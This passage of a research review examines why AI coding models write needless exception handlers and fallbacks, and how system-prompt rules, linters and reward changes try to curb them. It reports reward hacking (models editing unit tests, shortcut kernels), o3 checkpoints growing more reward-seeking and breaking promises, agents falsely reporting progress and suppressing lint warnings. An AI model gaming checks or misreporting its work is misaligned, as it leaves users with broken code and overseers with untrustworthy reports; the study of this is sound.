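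AutoTriton's training checked mainly for correct output and valid Triton syntax, and the model took more shortcuts afterward. It wrote at least one shortcut-free program for 11% of the combined tasks, compared with 49% for the model it started from. Loose rewards may not explain the whole increase, because AutoTriton had supervised fine-tuning as well as reinforcement learning. KernelLLM, which learned only from examples, also took more shortcuts than its starting model, so imitation can evidently spread shortcuts too.

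### How far the GPU results carry over

Fallbacks are unusually likely to pass tests in GPU tasks because PyTorch already provides a correct implementation. Most programs have no such substitute, so their fallbacks usually fail ordinary tests. The closest parallel in everyday programming is a request to replace or speed up working code, where an agent can keep the old code as a fallback and pass every test even if the new code never runs.

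The small models also failed most of their tasks, so each successful hack had a large influence on training. Many developers, including Mishra and colleagues, avoid this by leaving out tasks that are too hard for the model. An occasional fallback has less influence when honest solutions earn rewards too.

The same handler could be good practice in a published library, where it would let people run the program on chips that don't support the custom kernel. The models may well have learned the pattern from such code before reinforcement learning rewarded it for the wrong reason. Because this handler earns its reward by running, the GPU results don't explain obvious comments, checks for impossible values or handlers that never run.

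### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model might also write defensive code because it expects a grader to reward such code, even if none ever has. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested how much such expectations affect a model's coding style. The study, a collaboration between OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

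The researchers used four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from early to late in a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as style guides, news articles and meeting transcripts, about which coding styles various authorities prefer. The documents never described how AI models behave, so a copy couldn't pick up a style by imitating an AI model described in them.

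One of the three style choices was between try/except with a fallback and fail-fast code that uses `assert` or `raise`. The others were between two ways of building a list (comprehensions and for-loops) and between double and single quotation marks. For each choice, the researchers gave two copies opposite beliefs:

| | Grader prefers | OpenAI's leadership prefers |
|---|---|---|
| Copy A | try/except with a fallback | fail-fast code |
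| Copy B | fail-fast code | try/except with a fallback |

If copy A writes more handlers than copy B, the model follows the grader's preference over the leadership's, and if copy B writes more, it does the reverse. The beliefs about what each wants have to conflict, because a model may otherwise assume that everyone wants the same thing. In a pilot, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned of a fictional EU rule on coding style and concluded that the leadership must want it to comply.

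Højmark and colleagues measured the difference between the copies in log-odds:

`gap = logit R(grader for, other against) − logit R(grader against, other for)`

Here `R` is the share of programs that use a given style, such as try/except, and `logit R` is `ln(R / (1 − R))`. If 60% of copy A's programs use try/except and 30% of copy B's do, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4) − ln(0.3/0.7), or about 1.25, so the odds of using try/except are 3.5 times as high for copy A. A gap of zero means that the two authorities have equal influence.

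Log-odds give more weight to changes near 0% or 100%, where shares have little room to move. For example, a rise from 1% to 3% counts about as much as one from 50% to 75%.

The researchers compared four authorities: the grader, people who use AI to code, OpenAI's leadership, and EU law, which served as a control because it should matter least. They tested all six pairs on three style choices in both directions, which took 36 fine-tuned models for each checkpoint, or 144 in total.

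Each model then completed 14 coding evaluations. One consisted of 100 short Python tasks, such as picking out the names in a list that start with "A". Another, called Agentic Coding, used 133 programming exercises. The other 12 combined a small coding task with a dilemma, such as whether to falsify a safety report, but only the style of the code counted here.

### Siding with the grader grew during training

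The late checkpoint sided with the grader more than the early one did, whichever authority the grader was up against. The table shows the estimated probability that the gap grew between the two, with the three style choices averaged:

| Evaluation | Grader against users | Grader against leadership | Grader against EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python tasks | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Task requiring a broken promise | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
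| Ethical dilemma | 0.17 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Agentic Coding | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Average of all 14 evaluations | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These figures measure how certain it is that the gap grew, not how much it grew. The gap changed much less for pairs without the grader, although the probability that it grew still reached 0.98 for users versus EU law. The evidence is weak for Agentic Coding, the closest of the 14 to ordinary software work. Højmark and colleagues suggest that such tasks may prompt less thought about graders, or that the models may not have recalled the invented documents.

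A test of honesty in the same study shows the size of the change more clearly. In one task, a model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. The late checkpoint broke the promise in 87% of runs when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and in 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

The late checkpoint also mentioned the invented preferences more often in its reasoning, so it may simply have recalled them better. To check this, Højmark and colleagues repeated the analysis using only runs in which the model recalled the preferences correctly. The probability of growth was still at least 0.997 for each grader pair. But on the ten evaluations added for o3, this filter left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's runs, and often none, so the check relies on a small and unusual sample.

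### Results for error handling alone

The o3 averages combine all three style choices, so most of the growth could have come from quotation marks or lists. The study's other experiments provide more evidence about try/except.

In one experiment, the researchers stated the conflicting preferences in the prompt and didn't fine-tune the model. The early and late checkpoints both shifted towards the grader's preferred style on all three choices, including error handling, but the late checkpoint didn't side with the grader more than the early one. The researchers don't trust this method to rank checkpoints, because a model may recognise such a prompt as a test. They also had to tell the models to think about each authority's preferences, because the models often ignored those preferences otherwise.

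The clearest result for error handling comes from two other models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5. Redwood Research had trained a version of each with reinforcement learning on unit tests, and both versions learned to cheat by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues gave the original and cheating versions the same conflicting beliefs. On short Python tasks, both cheating versions sided with the grader on try/except more than the originals did, and the increase was much larger for gpt-oss-120b. For the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average difference between copies rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi.

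Training on tests can therefore make a model's error handling depend more on what it believes the grader rewards. This can lead to more handlers or fewer, depending on whether the model believes the grader rewards defensive or fail-fast code. To explain defensive bloat, one would also have to show that models normally believe graders reward it. Højmark and colleagues implanted the beliefs and didn't measure what o3 already believed about error handling.

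This finding partly connects the test-reward and reviewer explanations. A reward for passing tests may teach a model to adjust its output to graders. If the model also associates careful-looking code with graders' approval, it could write such code even though no reviewer was there to judge it.

### The same model before and after reinforcement learning

The closest evidence to a direct count of exception handlers is a side result in the same study. Before implanting any beliefs, Højmark and colleagues measured how often each o3 checkpoint used try/except on the short Python tasks. The share was "similarly close to the edge" of the scale at every checkpoint, while the shares for list-building and quotation marks became somewhat more extreme.

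The rest of the run thus did not appear to make handlers much more common on these tasks. This is weak evidence against the test-reward view. The early checkpoint had already been through some reinforcement learning, so the habit could have formed by then. The share was also already near 100%, so it had little room to grow. And a fallback has little chance to keep a program from failing when the task is to filter a list of names. It has more chances in a larger project, where packages may be missing and services unreliable.

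On the task that required a broken promise, both the original and the cheating version of Kimi K2.5 used try/except very rarely, if at all, whatever the invented documents said about it. This suggests that heavy training on unit tests doesn't always make a model add handlers. But all these measurements came after the extra fine-tuning, and they cover one model on one kind of task.

Neither result shows whether reinforcement learning makes a model write more needless handlers in realistic code. An experiment to find out would start with one model that has had pretraining and supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning. Researchers would train several copies on the same tasks for the same number of steps, changing only the reward:

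- One group of copies would get a reward for passing thorough tests, many of which require the program to raise an exception.
- Another would get the same reward from looser tests, in an environment where packages and services sometimes fail.
- A third would get the thorough tests plus a judge model's score for overall quality, without a rubric.
- A control group would continue supervised fine-tuning on its own correct programs, to show what extra practice does without reinforcement learning.

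At regular intervals, every copy would write code for new tasks, including some where the project rules out a particular failure. The researchers would count catch-all handlers, fallbacks, redundant checks and comments separately. They would compare programs that solve the same task, since a model could otherwise seem more defensive just because it had learned to solve longer problems.

Detecting a rise from 30% to 35% in the share of programs with a needless handler would take about 1,400 programs from each checkpoint. Each reward would also need several training runs, since a single run can drift towards a style by chance. A simpler first step would be to run the existing o3 checkpoints on Agentic Coding without implanted beliefs and count the handlers.

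### How the findings bear on each view

| Finding | Tests reward it | Graders like careful-looking code | It is a reasonable or inherited default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallbacks to PyTorch earned high scores | Favours | Untouched | Untouched |
| Qwen3-8B took shortcuts before kernel training | Untouched | Untouched | Slightly favours inheritance |
| o3 sided with the grader more as training went on | Untouched | Favours one version | Counts slightly against |
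| Training on tests made try/except depend more on beliefs about the grader | Slightly favours | Favours one version | Counts slightly against |
| o3's use of try/except was similar at all four checkpoints | Counts slightly against | Counts slightly against | Slightly favours |
| Kimi K2.5 rarely used try/except before or after training on tests | Counts slightly against | Untouched | Untouched |

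The best example of a cause at work supports the test-reward view, but only for fallbacks that rescue a failing program. The two results closest to a count of handlers do not support the view. They are too limited to refute it, because neither covers the large, unreliable projects where fallbacks should earn the most reward.

These experiments support the reviewer view only in the version where the model responds to what it expects a grader to want. None of them tested whether real raters or judge models reward exception handlers. The best evidence that they do is still the secure-coding experiment, in which some models trained to prefer secure code added try/except blocks.

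Within the default view, inheritance from existing code explains the fallbacks better than good judgment does. Models could have learned both fallbacks and shortcuts from that code, and o3's steady use of try/except fits a habit formed early. Good judgment doesn't explain error handling that a model chooses to suit a grader rather than the program.

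## Correcting the style with instructions

Developers and users can try to correct defensive bloat by telling a model how to write code, without retraining it. AI companies put standing instructions in a system prompt, which the model receives before the user's first message. Users add their own rules to a request or to a project's instruction file, often named `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules against the handlers and fallbacks that programmers complain about.

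### Two rules against needless handlers

*Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI's guide to a coding model from February 2026, recommends a system prompt with the line "No broad catches or silent defaults". The prompt also bans "success-shaped fallbacks", meaning fallbacks that make a failure look like success, and tells the agent to pass errors on or report them. OpenAI also advises keeping comments rare and gives "Assigns the value to the variable" as an example of one to leave out.

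OpenAI seems to have added the rule on error handling later than the one on comments. The prompt began as the default for an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The version that OpenAI (2025) released on 19 November already included the rule that comments should be rare, but not the section that now bans broad catches. OpenAI writes that it refined the prompt using internal tests of correctness, completeness, quality, tool use and readiness to act, but doesn't explain which result, if any, led to the ban.

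Anthropic's rule is aimed more at needless code than at code that fails silently. *Prompting best practices*, which Anthropic updates as it releases models, warns that Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and 4.6 (February 2026) tend to overengineer by adding extra files, unnecessary abstractions and flexibility nobody asked for. Error handling comes up only in the suggested remedy: "Don't add error handling, fallbacks, or validation for scenarios that can't happen." The remedy also tells Claude to trust the program's own code, validate data only at system boundaries, and comment only where the logic isn't self-evident.

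Anthropic also used this rule in its own product, Claude Code. A copy of the system prompt on CodeDocs Vault, a third-party site, contains the same sentence.

The two rules overlap less than they seem to. OpenAI's is mainly about what the code does with an error, and Anthropic's is about whether the error can occur at all. They give different answers for some of the earlier examples:

| Code | OpenAI's rule | Anthropic's rule |
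|---|---|---|
| `except Exception: return 0` around a database query | Forbids it | Doesn't clearly forbid it |
| "Unknown" as the default for a key that always exists | Forbids it | Forbids it |
| A check that raises an exception if a guaranteed value is missing | Allows it | Forbids it |
| `except OperationalError` that logs the error and shows "Price unavailable" | Allows it | Allows it |

The first row is the code that showed customers "$0". It is the most harmful of the four, but a model could follow Anthropic's rule and still write it, because database queries sometimes fail. The code in the third row is unnecessary but hides no errors, so OpenAI's rule doesn't apply to it.

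Google's instructions are more general. The prompt for its command-line coding agent, which simonw posted in *System prompt for Gemini CLI*, requires the agent to follow a project's existing conventions rigorously. In February 2026, NTaylorMullen rewrote the prompt in *feat(core): overhaul system prompt for rigor, integrity, and intent alignment* to improve engineering rigor and bring the agent's work closer to what users intend. Following conventions keeps fallbacks out of a project that avoids them, but would encourage more catch-alls in a project already full of them.

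### Newer models and shorter prompts

Anthropic's guide now covers Claude Fable 5.2, but its warning about overengineering still names only Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Anthropic asks readers to assume that advice naming a model was measured on that model, and to test it before applying it to another.

Newer Claude models still have the habit to some extent. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* repeats the rule on error handling almost word for word, as a way to prevent unrequested tidying when the model runs at a high effort setting, which makes it work longer on a task. It also warns that Fable 5 can write comments that describe what the next line does. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* lists keeping to the scope of a task among the behaviours that most often need adjusting.

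OpenAI's newer guides contain no rule on error handling. In the latest, *Using GPT-6.2*, the company writes that GPT-6.2 Astra tends to produce more efficient, higher-quality code than earlier models. The suggested prompt includes instructions to write readable code and comments, reuse existing functions, and add few helper functions. *Using GPT-5.6* also lacks a rule on error handling, yet GPT-5.6 Sol took many unnecessary precautions in Luo and colleagues' tests, so a missing rule is poor evidence that a model no longer writes over-defensive code.

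Both companies have also come to prefer shorter prompts. In September 2025, OpenAI (2025) summed up its advice for GPT-5-Codex as "less is more" and warned that too many instructions can reduce quality. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that leaner system prompts raised coding agents' scores by roughly 10–15% and used 41–66% fewer tokens in a sample of internal tests, though it calls these ranges directional. The tests measured the effect of removing repetition and excess detail, so they don't show whether one short rule about fallbacks helps.

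Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (24 July 2026) reports that the company cut more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5. Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting* describes a user's capture of the prompt, which shows a similar cut for Opus 4.8, from 2,686 words to 830, or to 514 with the memory feature off.

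The old prompt told Claude to write no comments by default, and never more than one short line. The new one tells it to match the surrounding code, including how many comments that code has. Anthropic doesn't say what happened to the rule on error handling.

Anthropic found no measurable loss on its coding evaluations after the cut. But an evaluation that scores only whether code works wouldn't detect extra handlers, and Anthropic doesn't describe what its evaluations measure. Opus 5 took more unnecessary precautions than any of the other seven models Luo and colleagues compared.

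### What the rules reveal about the cause

The published rules show that OpenAI and Anthropic considered the behaviour worth correcting. A system prompt takes up space in every request, and the companies are trying to save that space. OpenAI advises keeping style guidance only if it reflects a product requirement or corrects a measured gap. By that standard, someone saw broad catches and silent defaults often enough to justify rules against them.

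The rules aren't evidence of where the habit came from, since they would be just as useful if models had learned it from test rewards, from raters or from human code. In the same guide, Anthropic warns that Claude can focus too heavily on making tests pass, but that warning concerns hard-coded answers and workarounds. Anthropic doesn't connect it to error handling, so it doesn't clearly support the view that the habit came from test rewards.

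Goedecke allowed that fallbacks might come from a hidden instruction. The Codex and Claude Code prompts are evidence against this, since both contain instructions to avoid fallbacks, but other parts of a prompt can still encourage them. OpenAI's Codex prompt also has instructions to make reasonable assumptions when details are missing and to complete a working version of the feature. An agent that can't reach an outside service might treat that as permission to fill in placeholder data.

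### Rules that users write

Programmers often write more specific rules than the companies do. Some tell the agent to let errors reach the calling code instead of logging a warning and carrying on, and never to return an invalid default after an error. Others tell it to assume that data exists if it always should. In Python, that means avoiding `hasattr` and `getattr` for fields that every object of a given type has. `hasattr` tests whether a field exists, and `getattr` can supply a default if it doesn't, so using either suggests to a reader that the field may be missing.

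The crudest method is to repeat an instruction. Goedecke mentions a discussion among Cursor users who blamed reinforcement learning for fallbacks, and says that repeating "DO NOT WRITE FALLBACK CODE" several times supposedly prevents them.

Both companies now advise against that style for newer models. In OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5*, the company recommends keeping words such as ALWAYS and NEVER for rules that have no exceptions. For matters of judgment, it recommends explaining how to decide. Willison notes that lists of prohibitions can reduce the quality of results from the latest Claude models. Anthropic also recommends giving the reason for a rule, because Claude can apply the reason to cases that the rule doesn't mention. For Goedecke's wiki project, such a rule might read:

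> This is a prototype for comparing ways to group pages. If the Louvain method fails, stop with an error, because results from a substitute method would make the comparison worthless.

This rule specifies which failure matters and what a fallback would ruin. It still lets the agent handle other errors, such as a lost connection while it downloads the pages.

Users can also ask the model to go back through its changes after writing the code and replace every placeholder returned after a failure with a descriptive exception. A model that breaks a rule while working on a task can often recognise the violation when it checks for it. Anthropic similarly recommends having Claude write a draft, review it against stated criteria and then revise it. It adds that, with Fable 5, a separate agent that hasn't seen the earlier work tends to review it better than the agent that did it.

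KatanaLarp's models found far more failures when asked about specific circumstances than when asked for a general review, so a request to find substitute values should work better than a request to check the code. An open-ended request to find and fix problems could make defensive bloat worse, since Lawson found that agents told to keep fixing bugs add one patch after another.

### Whether agents obey

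OpenAI and Anthropic don't report how many handlers a model writes with and without their rules. The closest figures come from Luo and colleagues' tests, in which stating a limit in the request cut the share of runs with excess work by about two-thirds. These limits described what the user needed rather than giving an order, so a direct rule might work better. On the other hand, each limit applied to a single task, while a standing rule has to hold for everything the agent writes.

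Agents responded much less to facts in a project's files than to statements in the request. A rule in `AGENTS.md` should work more like a statement in the request, because Codex inserts that file's contents near the start of the conversation as a user message, and OpenAI trained the model to follow such messages closely.

Agents on long tasks sometimes report progress they haven't made, which, like a silent fallback, makes failed work look successful. In one of its own tests, Anthropic found that instructing Fable 5 to check every claim against an actual result before reporting it nearly eliminated these false reports, even on tasks designed to provoke them. Anthropic gives no figures, and the test covered what the agent told the user, not how its code handled errors.

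Developers say their newer models also follow instructions better in general. Anthropic found that, with Fable 5, a short request for brevity works as well as a list of every wordy habit to avoid, including narrating comments. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes GPT-6 Astra as better at following instructions than the company's earlier models.

Other evidence suggests that instructions don't always work. The frontpage user who wanted fail-fast code had to keep reminding Claude, and the models in Højmark and colleagues' study often ignored coding preferences stated in the prompt. The study is weaker evidence than if the models had ignored a direct instruction, because the preferences belonged to third parties and conflicted with each other.

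The paired tasks in *ParanoiaEval* would be a good direct test of Anthropic's rule. Researchers could give agents both versions of each task, with and without the rule. A good rule would make precautions rarer when the failure is impossible, but not when it could happen. Detecting a fall in precautions from 30% to 20% of runs in the impossible cases would take about 290 runs with the rule and 290 without it.

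### Forgotten and conflicting rules

A model can become less likely to follow rules during a long session. Anthropic warns in its Claude Code documentation that the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once, fills up fast and that performance degrades as it does. Project rules appear near the start of a Codex conversation, so after hours of work, a lot of code and command output may separate them from the line the agent is writing.

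Anthropic found that earlier Claude models sometimes had to be given an instruction more than once, and were more likely to follow instructions near the end of the context than near the start. This could explain why repeating a ban on fallback code seemed to help Cursor users. Anthropic describes Fable 5 as much better at retaining instructions over long tasks. Yet for its successor, Fable 5.1, Anthropic recommends resending one instruction, about running tools in parallel, after each round of tool results. A user could also resend a rule about fallbacks, or check the code for fallbacks in a new session at the end.

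Instructions can also conflict with each other. When Anthropic staff read records of their own use of Claude Code, they found instructions to add appropriate documentation and to write no comments in the same request. Claude usually worked out what the user wanted, but resolving the contradiction took effort. OpenAI strongly recommends checking instruction files for such conflicts because GPT-6 Astra is more sensitive to them than earlier models.

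Rules about error handling are prone to these conflicts. Some of the rule files that Sun and colleagues collected require the agent to validate all input, whereas Anthropic's rule limits validation to system boundaries, so an agent that receives both has to choose between them. In Codex, developers can avoid some of these conflicts by keeping separate `AGENTS.md` files in different folders, since the rules closest to the agent's working folder take precedence. The rules could then require validation in the folder that handles web requests and forbid it elsewhere.

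### Overcorrection

A model can also apply a rule too literally. Read that way, "DO NOT WRITE FALLBACK CODE" rules out even the handler that marks an order "payment unconfirmed", which passes the test for a justified handler. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 as interpreting prompts literally and thoroughly, so users have to word a ban more carefully when a model follows instructions better.

Anthropic's strict rule on comments was wrong for some requests, because users may want documentation and complicated code may need a long explanation. Anthropic accepted this at first because older models' comments were often incorrect without the rule. Banning comments can also affect the code itself, since some models in Pan and colleagues' study solved fewer problems without them.

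Anthropic's rule on error handling covers only "scenarios that can't happen" rather than banning error handling outright, so the model has to identify those scenarios, which it often can't do. The rule can help a model that correctly classifies a failure as impossible but adds a guard out of habit, though not one that wrongly classifies the failure as possible. It may also do harm if the model mistakes a system boundary for internal code, for example by trusting the reply from another team's service as if it came from a function in the same program.

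OpenAI's rule is easier to apply, since anyone can see from the code whether a handler catches every exception. But one line prohibits returning early on invalid input without logging or notifying anyone, so an agent could conclude that returning a default is acceptable if it logs the problem. For example, the price function that returned 0 after every failed query also logged a warning.

### Automatic checks

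A project can enforce part of such a rule with a linter, a program that searches code for forbidden patterns without running it. Pylint, a common linter for Python, warns about `except Exception` unless the handler raises an exception. Ruff, another Python linter, can also flag a handler that contains only `pass`, like the one that hid the failed receipt email. If the project rejects any change that triggers a warning, the agent has to rewrite the handler, even if it read the rules long ago.

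Linters match patterns in code and can't determine whether a fallback makes sense. If the price function caught only `OperationalError` and returned 0, Pylint's check for broad handlers wouldn't flag it, and customers would still see "$0" whenever the connection dropped. The check also wouldn't flag `LABELS.get("paid", "Unknown")`, because a default is reasonable for a key that may be missing. Tests that make the query fail on purpose can catch the "$0" fallback if they check what the page shows.

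The same check can reject good code. Shore's single handler at the top of a program has to catch every unexpected exception, so the project needs to exempt it. Pylint and Ruff both let programmers do this with a comment that switches off a warning for one line. An agent can add the same comment to a bad handler to get its change to pass, so a person should approve each new exemption.

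## Correcting the style by changing the training reward

A developer who controls a model's training can change the reward so that the model writes plainer code by default, rather than relying on an instruction to work every time the model reads it. Several companies say they do this, and one academic experiment shows that it can reduce oversized edits. However, the published results measure code quality in general, not error handling.

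### What companies have added to the reward

Cognition described such a reward in October 2025. Teo, Jha and colleagues, in *Introducing SWE-1.5*, write that models have no incentive to write high-quality code if their reward comes only from checks such as unit tests. In their view, this produces "AI slop", which is wordy code with too many try-catch blocks. They trained the coding model SWE-1.5 on tasks that use up to three graders:

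- Tests check that the code works.
- Rubrics score the quality of the code and the model's approach.
- An agent with a web browser tries out the finished feature.

The browser agent could catch some fallbacks that tests miss. It might notice that a product page wrongly showed a price of "$0", but only if the query failed during its visit. Cognition also had experts look for ways to cheat the graders, which revealed many gaps in the tests.

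Teo and colleagues don't report whether SWE-1.5 wrote fewer try-catch blocks as a result. Their published benchmark result is from SWE-Bench Pro, which scores only whether the code works. They trained the model at a relatively small scale and expected a stronger effect on code quality in later models. When Cognition scaled up reinforcement learning for the next model, it noticed a different kind of over-caution. *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* reports that the model overthought problems and checked its own work excessively.

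Cosine, another company that trains coding models, deducts reward for clutter. Cosine's *Training Against Slop* (2026) lists four things that lower the score of a patch even if it completes the task:

- unnecessary branches, deep nesting and over-engineering
- new code that duplicates something the project already has
- unused variables, imports and leftover logic
- departures from the project's conventions

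Cosine also rewards small patches and reuse of existing code. It grades each patch together with the surrounding project, since a function can look fine alone and still duplicate another one.

None of the four deductions is specifically for error handling. The first would probably cover a needless handler, because the handler adds a branch, but `except Exception: return 0` is only two lines, so the deduction might be very small. The last deduction, like Google's instruction to follow conventions, could even encourage catch-alls in a project that already has many.

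Cosine reports that its model, Lumen Outpost, scored 5.6 percentage points higher on Slop-Bench than Kimi K2.6, the model it started from. Cosine calls this a gain of about 28%, which implies a rise from roughly 20% to 26%. The announcement doesn't say who made Slop-Bench or link it to Snorkel AI's similarly named *SlopCode Bench*, a leaderboard that tracks how much code deteriorates as agents keep extending it. The maker matters because a benchmark that measures the same things as the reward would naturally show a gain. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the deductions from that of the rest of the training.

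A simpler grader is a static checker, such as a linter. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) describes a reward based on a checker that looks for unused variables, unreachable code, poor style and complexity. This kind of reward is easy to provide because it needs no tests or reference solution. A static checker can find a line that comes after a `return`, but it usually can't tell that a value is never missing because another team always fills it in.

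Cursor has published a method for correcting one mistake at a time. According to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), Cursor inserts a short hint at the point where the model went wrong, then trains the model to behave as if the hint were there even when it isn't. In Cursor's example, which doesn't involve code style, the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, and the hint lists the available tools. A hint such as "this value is never missing" could target a single redundant check in the same way, whereas a reward for the whole attempt affects every line.

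The instructions that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published for their agents don't reveal whether the companies also penalize needless handlers in training.

### Training a model to leave working code alone

The best measurements come from *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026), a National University of Singapore study of over-editing, which means fixing a bug correctly but changing more code than the fix requires. The researchers put one or two small bugs in each of 400 short Python functions, for example by changing `<` to `<=`. The smallest repair is to undo those changes, so they knew in advance how large a repair needed to be.

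In one case, the smallest repair changed a single line. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60 to check the input, convert data types and handle missing numbers. Both repairs passed all five tests.

To measure the size of an edit, Zhu and colleagues counted how many tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the buggy function into the repaired one. They divided this by the length of the longer version, and subtracted the same figure for the smallest repair:

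`excess = distance(buggy, model's repair) − distance(buggy, smallest repair)`

If a function has 100 tokens and the smallest repair replaces one, a model that replaces 21 has an excess of 0.21 − 0.01, or 0.20. The researchers also measured added cognitive complexity, a score that rises with extra branches and nesting.

Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing which models had written them. When most of them found one repair easier to review, that repair had the smaller excess 95% of the time, but it added less complexity only 73% of the time.

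Over-editing overlaps heavily with defensive bloat. Among 530 working repairs with an excess of at least 0.5, GPT-5.5 labelled 64% as adding broad validation, checks or fallbacks. It labelled 63% as solving the task from scratch instead of fixing the bug, and only 3% as adding a backup resource or hard-coded data.

Over-editing varied greatly between models, with an average excess of 0.07 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.30 for GPT-5.5. In an April 2026 Hacker News discussion, *Over-editing refers to a model modifying code beyond what is necessary*, Willison wrote that he hadn't seen over-editing in Claude Code or Codex for quite a while. Zhu and colleagues gave the models a single function and no agent software, so his experience doesn't contradict their results.

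They then tried to train the habit out of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, using 4,141 buggy programs. They compared four methods:

- **Imitating the smallest repairs:** the model learned from repairs that exactly undid the bugs.
- **Imitating its own best repairs:** the model wrote eight repairs for each program and learned from the three smallest that passed.
- **Preference training:** the model learned to prefer its smallest passing repair to its largest.
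- **Reinforcement learning:** the model made 16 attempts at each program and earned `0.1 − excess` for a repair that passed the tests and −0.2 for one that failed.

In the last method, the smallest repair gets a reward of 0.1, and a working repair with an excess of 0.2 gets −0.1. If the excess is above 0.3, a working repair gets a lower reward than a failed one.

The table shows how each version did on kinds of bugs that weren't in the training data. The last column is the score on LiveCodeBench, a set of general coding problems. The untrained model scored 32.6% on LiveCodeBench.

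| Training method | Repairs that passed | Excess | Added complexity | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating the smallest repairs | 45.8% | −0.008 | 0.006 | 17.7% |
| Imitating its own best repairs | 78.0% | 0.107 | 0.501 | 25.7% |
| Preference training | 78.7% | 0.092 | 0.348 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.2% | 0.050 | 0.185 | 33.2% |

The model trained to imitate the smallest repairs fixed 93% of programs with familiar kinds of bug but fewer than half of those with new kinds, so it had mostly learned to undo particular changes. It also lost almost half its general coding ability. Reinforcement learning produced small repairs without any such loss.

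The result also held for real bugs in Java, which the training didn't cover. The average repair by the 4-billion-parameter model shrank from 52 changed tokens to 35, while the share of bugs it fixed fell only slightly, from 7.4% to 7.0%. Both shares are low, so the comparison rests on few repairs.

Zhu and colleagues also varied the reward in reinforcement learning:

| Reward | Repairs that passed | Excess | Added complexity |
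|---|---|---|---|
| Passing the tests only | 73.5% | 0.189 | 0.677 |
| Tests and edit size | 78.2% | 0.050 | 0.185 |
| Tests, edit size and complexity | 77.0% | 0.151 | 0.769 |

When rewarded only for passing tests, the model still wrote bulky repairs. Penalizing edit size cut the excess by almost three-quarters, and more repairs passed. But when the researchers also penalized complexity, the repairs became more complex than with no penalty. They suspect that the complexity measure is too coarse for such small repairs. Cosine also penalizes complexity, so this result is a reason to measure the effect of each of its deductions.

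Zhu and colleagues got nearly the same excess, 0.051, when they trained only a small set of added weights and left the original model unchanged. They conclude that minimal editing is mostly a preference rather than a new coding skill.

A penalty on edit size suits small repairs, where the right answer is almost identical to the code the model received. A new feature has no known smallest solution, so a model that lost reward for every extra line might leave out justified handlers along with the useless ones.

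### Grading code as a maintainer would

For larger tasks, someone has to decide which extra code is worth having. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which open-source maintainers make that decision. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. The benchmark tests whether the maintainer would merge the agent's patch into the project.

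Each task has a list of criteria, some of which are blockers. A patch that fails any blocker scores 0. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. Several kinds of check decide whether it meets them:

- Tests check that the patch works, and other commands check that it builds and follows the project's style rules.
- The tests the agent wrote must fail on the original code, which shows that they detect the problem.
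- Limits on files and changed lines check that the patch stays within the task.
- A language model reviews qualities such as readability and design.

In one task, the agent had to send every warning in a C++ program through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 sent only the first line through the function and printed the rest directly. The output was correct, so no test of the program's current behavior would detect the problem. But the patch failed a blocker because, if someone later changed where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its output, only the first line of each multi-line warning would go to the new place.

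Each task's author tests its grading criteria before the task is used, by trying to pass with a deliberately bad solution and trying to write a valid one that the criteria wrongly reject. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an outside description of the benchmark, reports that an agent also scores 0 if it looks up the solution on the internet.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version in October, with larger tasks and 43% more blockers. The newest scores come from Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026), published on 24 November:

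| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 46.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 43.8 |
| SWE-2.1 | 41.3 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.9 |
| Muse Wonder | 25.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 | 19.9 |

A patch that clears every blocker can still lose points for style, so a score of 47.3 doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 47.3% of the patches. The scores also don't show how many points a model lost for needless handlers.

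*SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cognition now also uses principles it developed for FrontierCode when training its own models. SWE-1.7 scored 42.3% on the main part of FrontierCode 1.1, compared with 30.1% for the model it started from. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks for agents, also rose from 72.7% to 81.5%, so it had become more capable in general.

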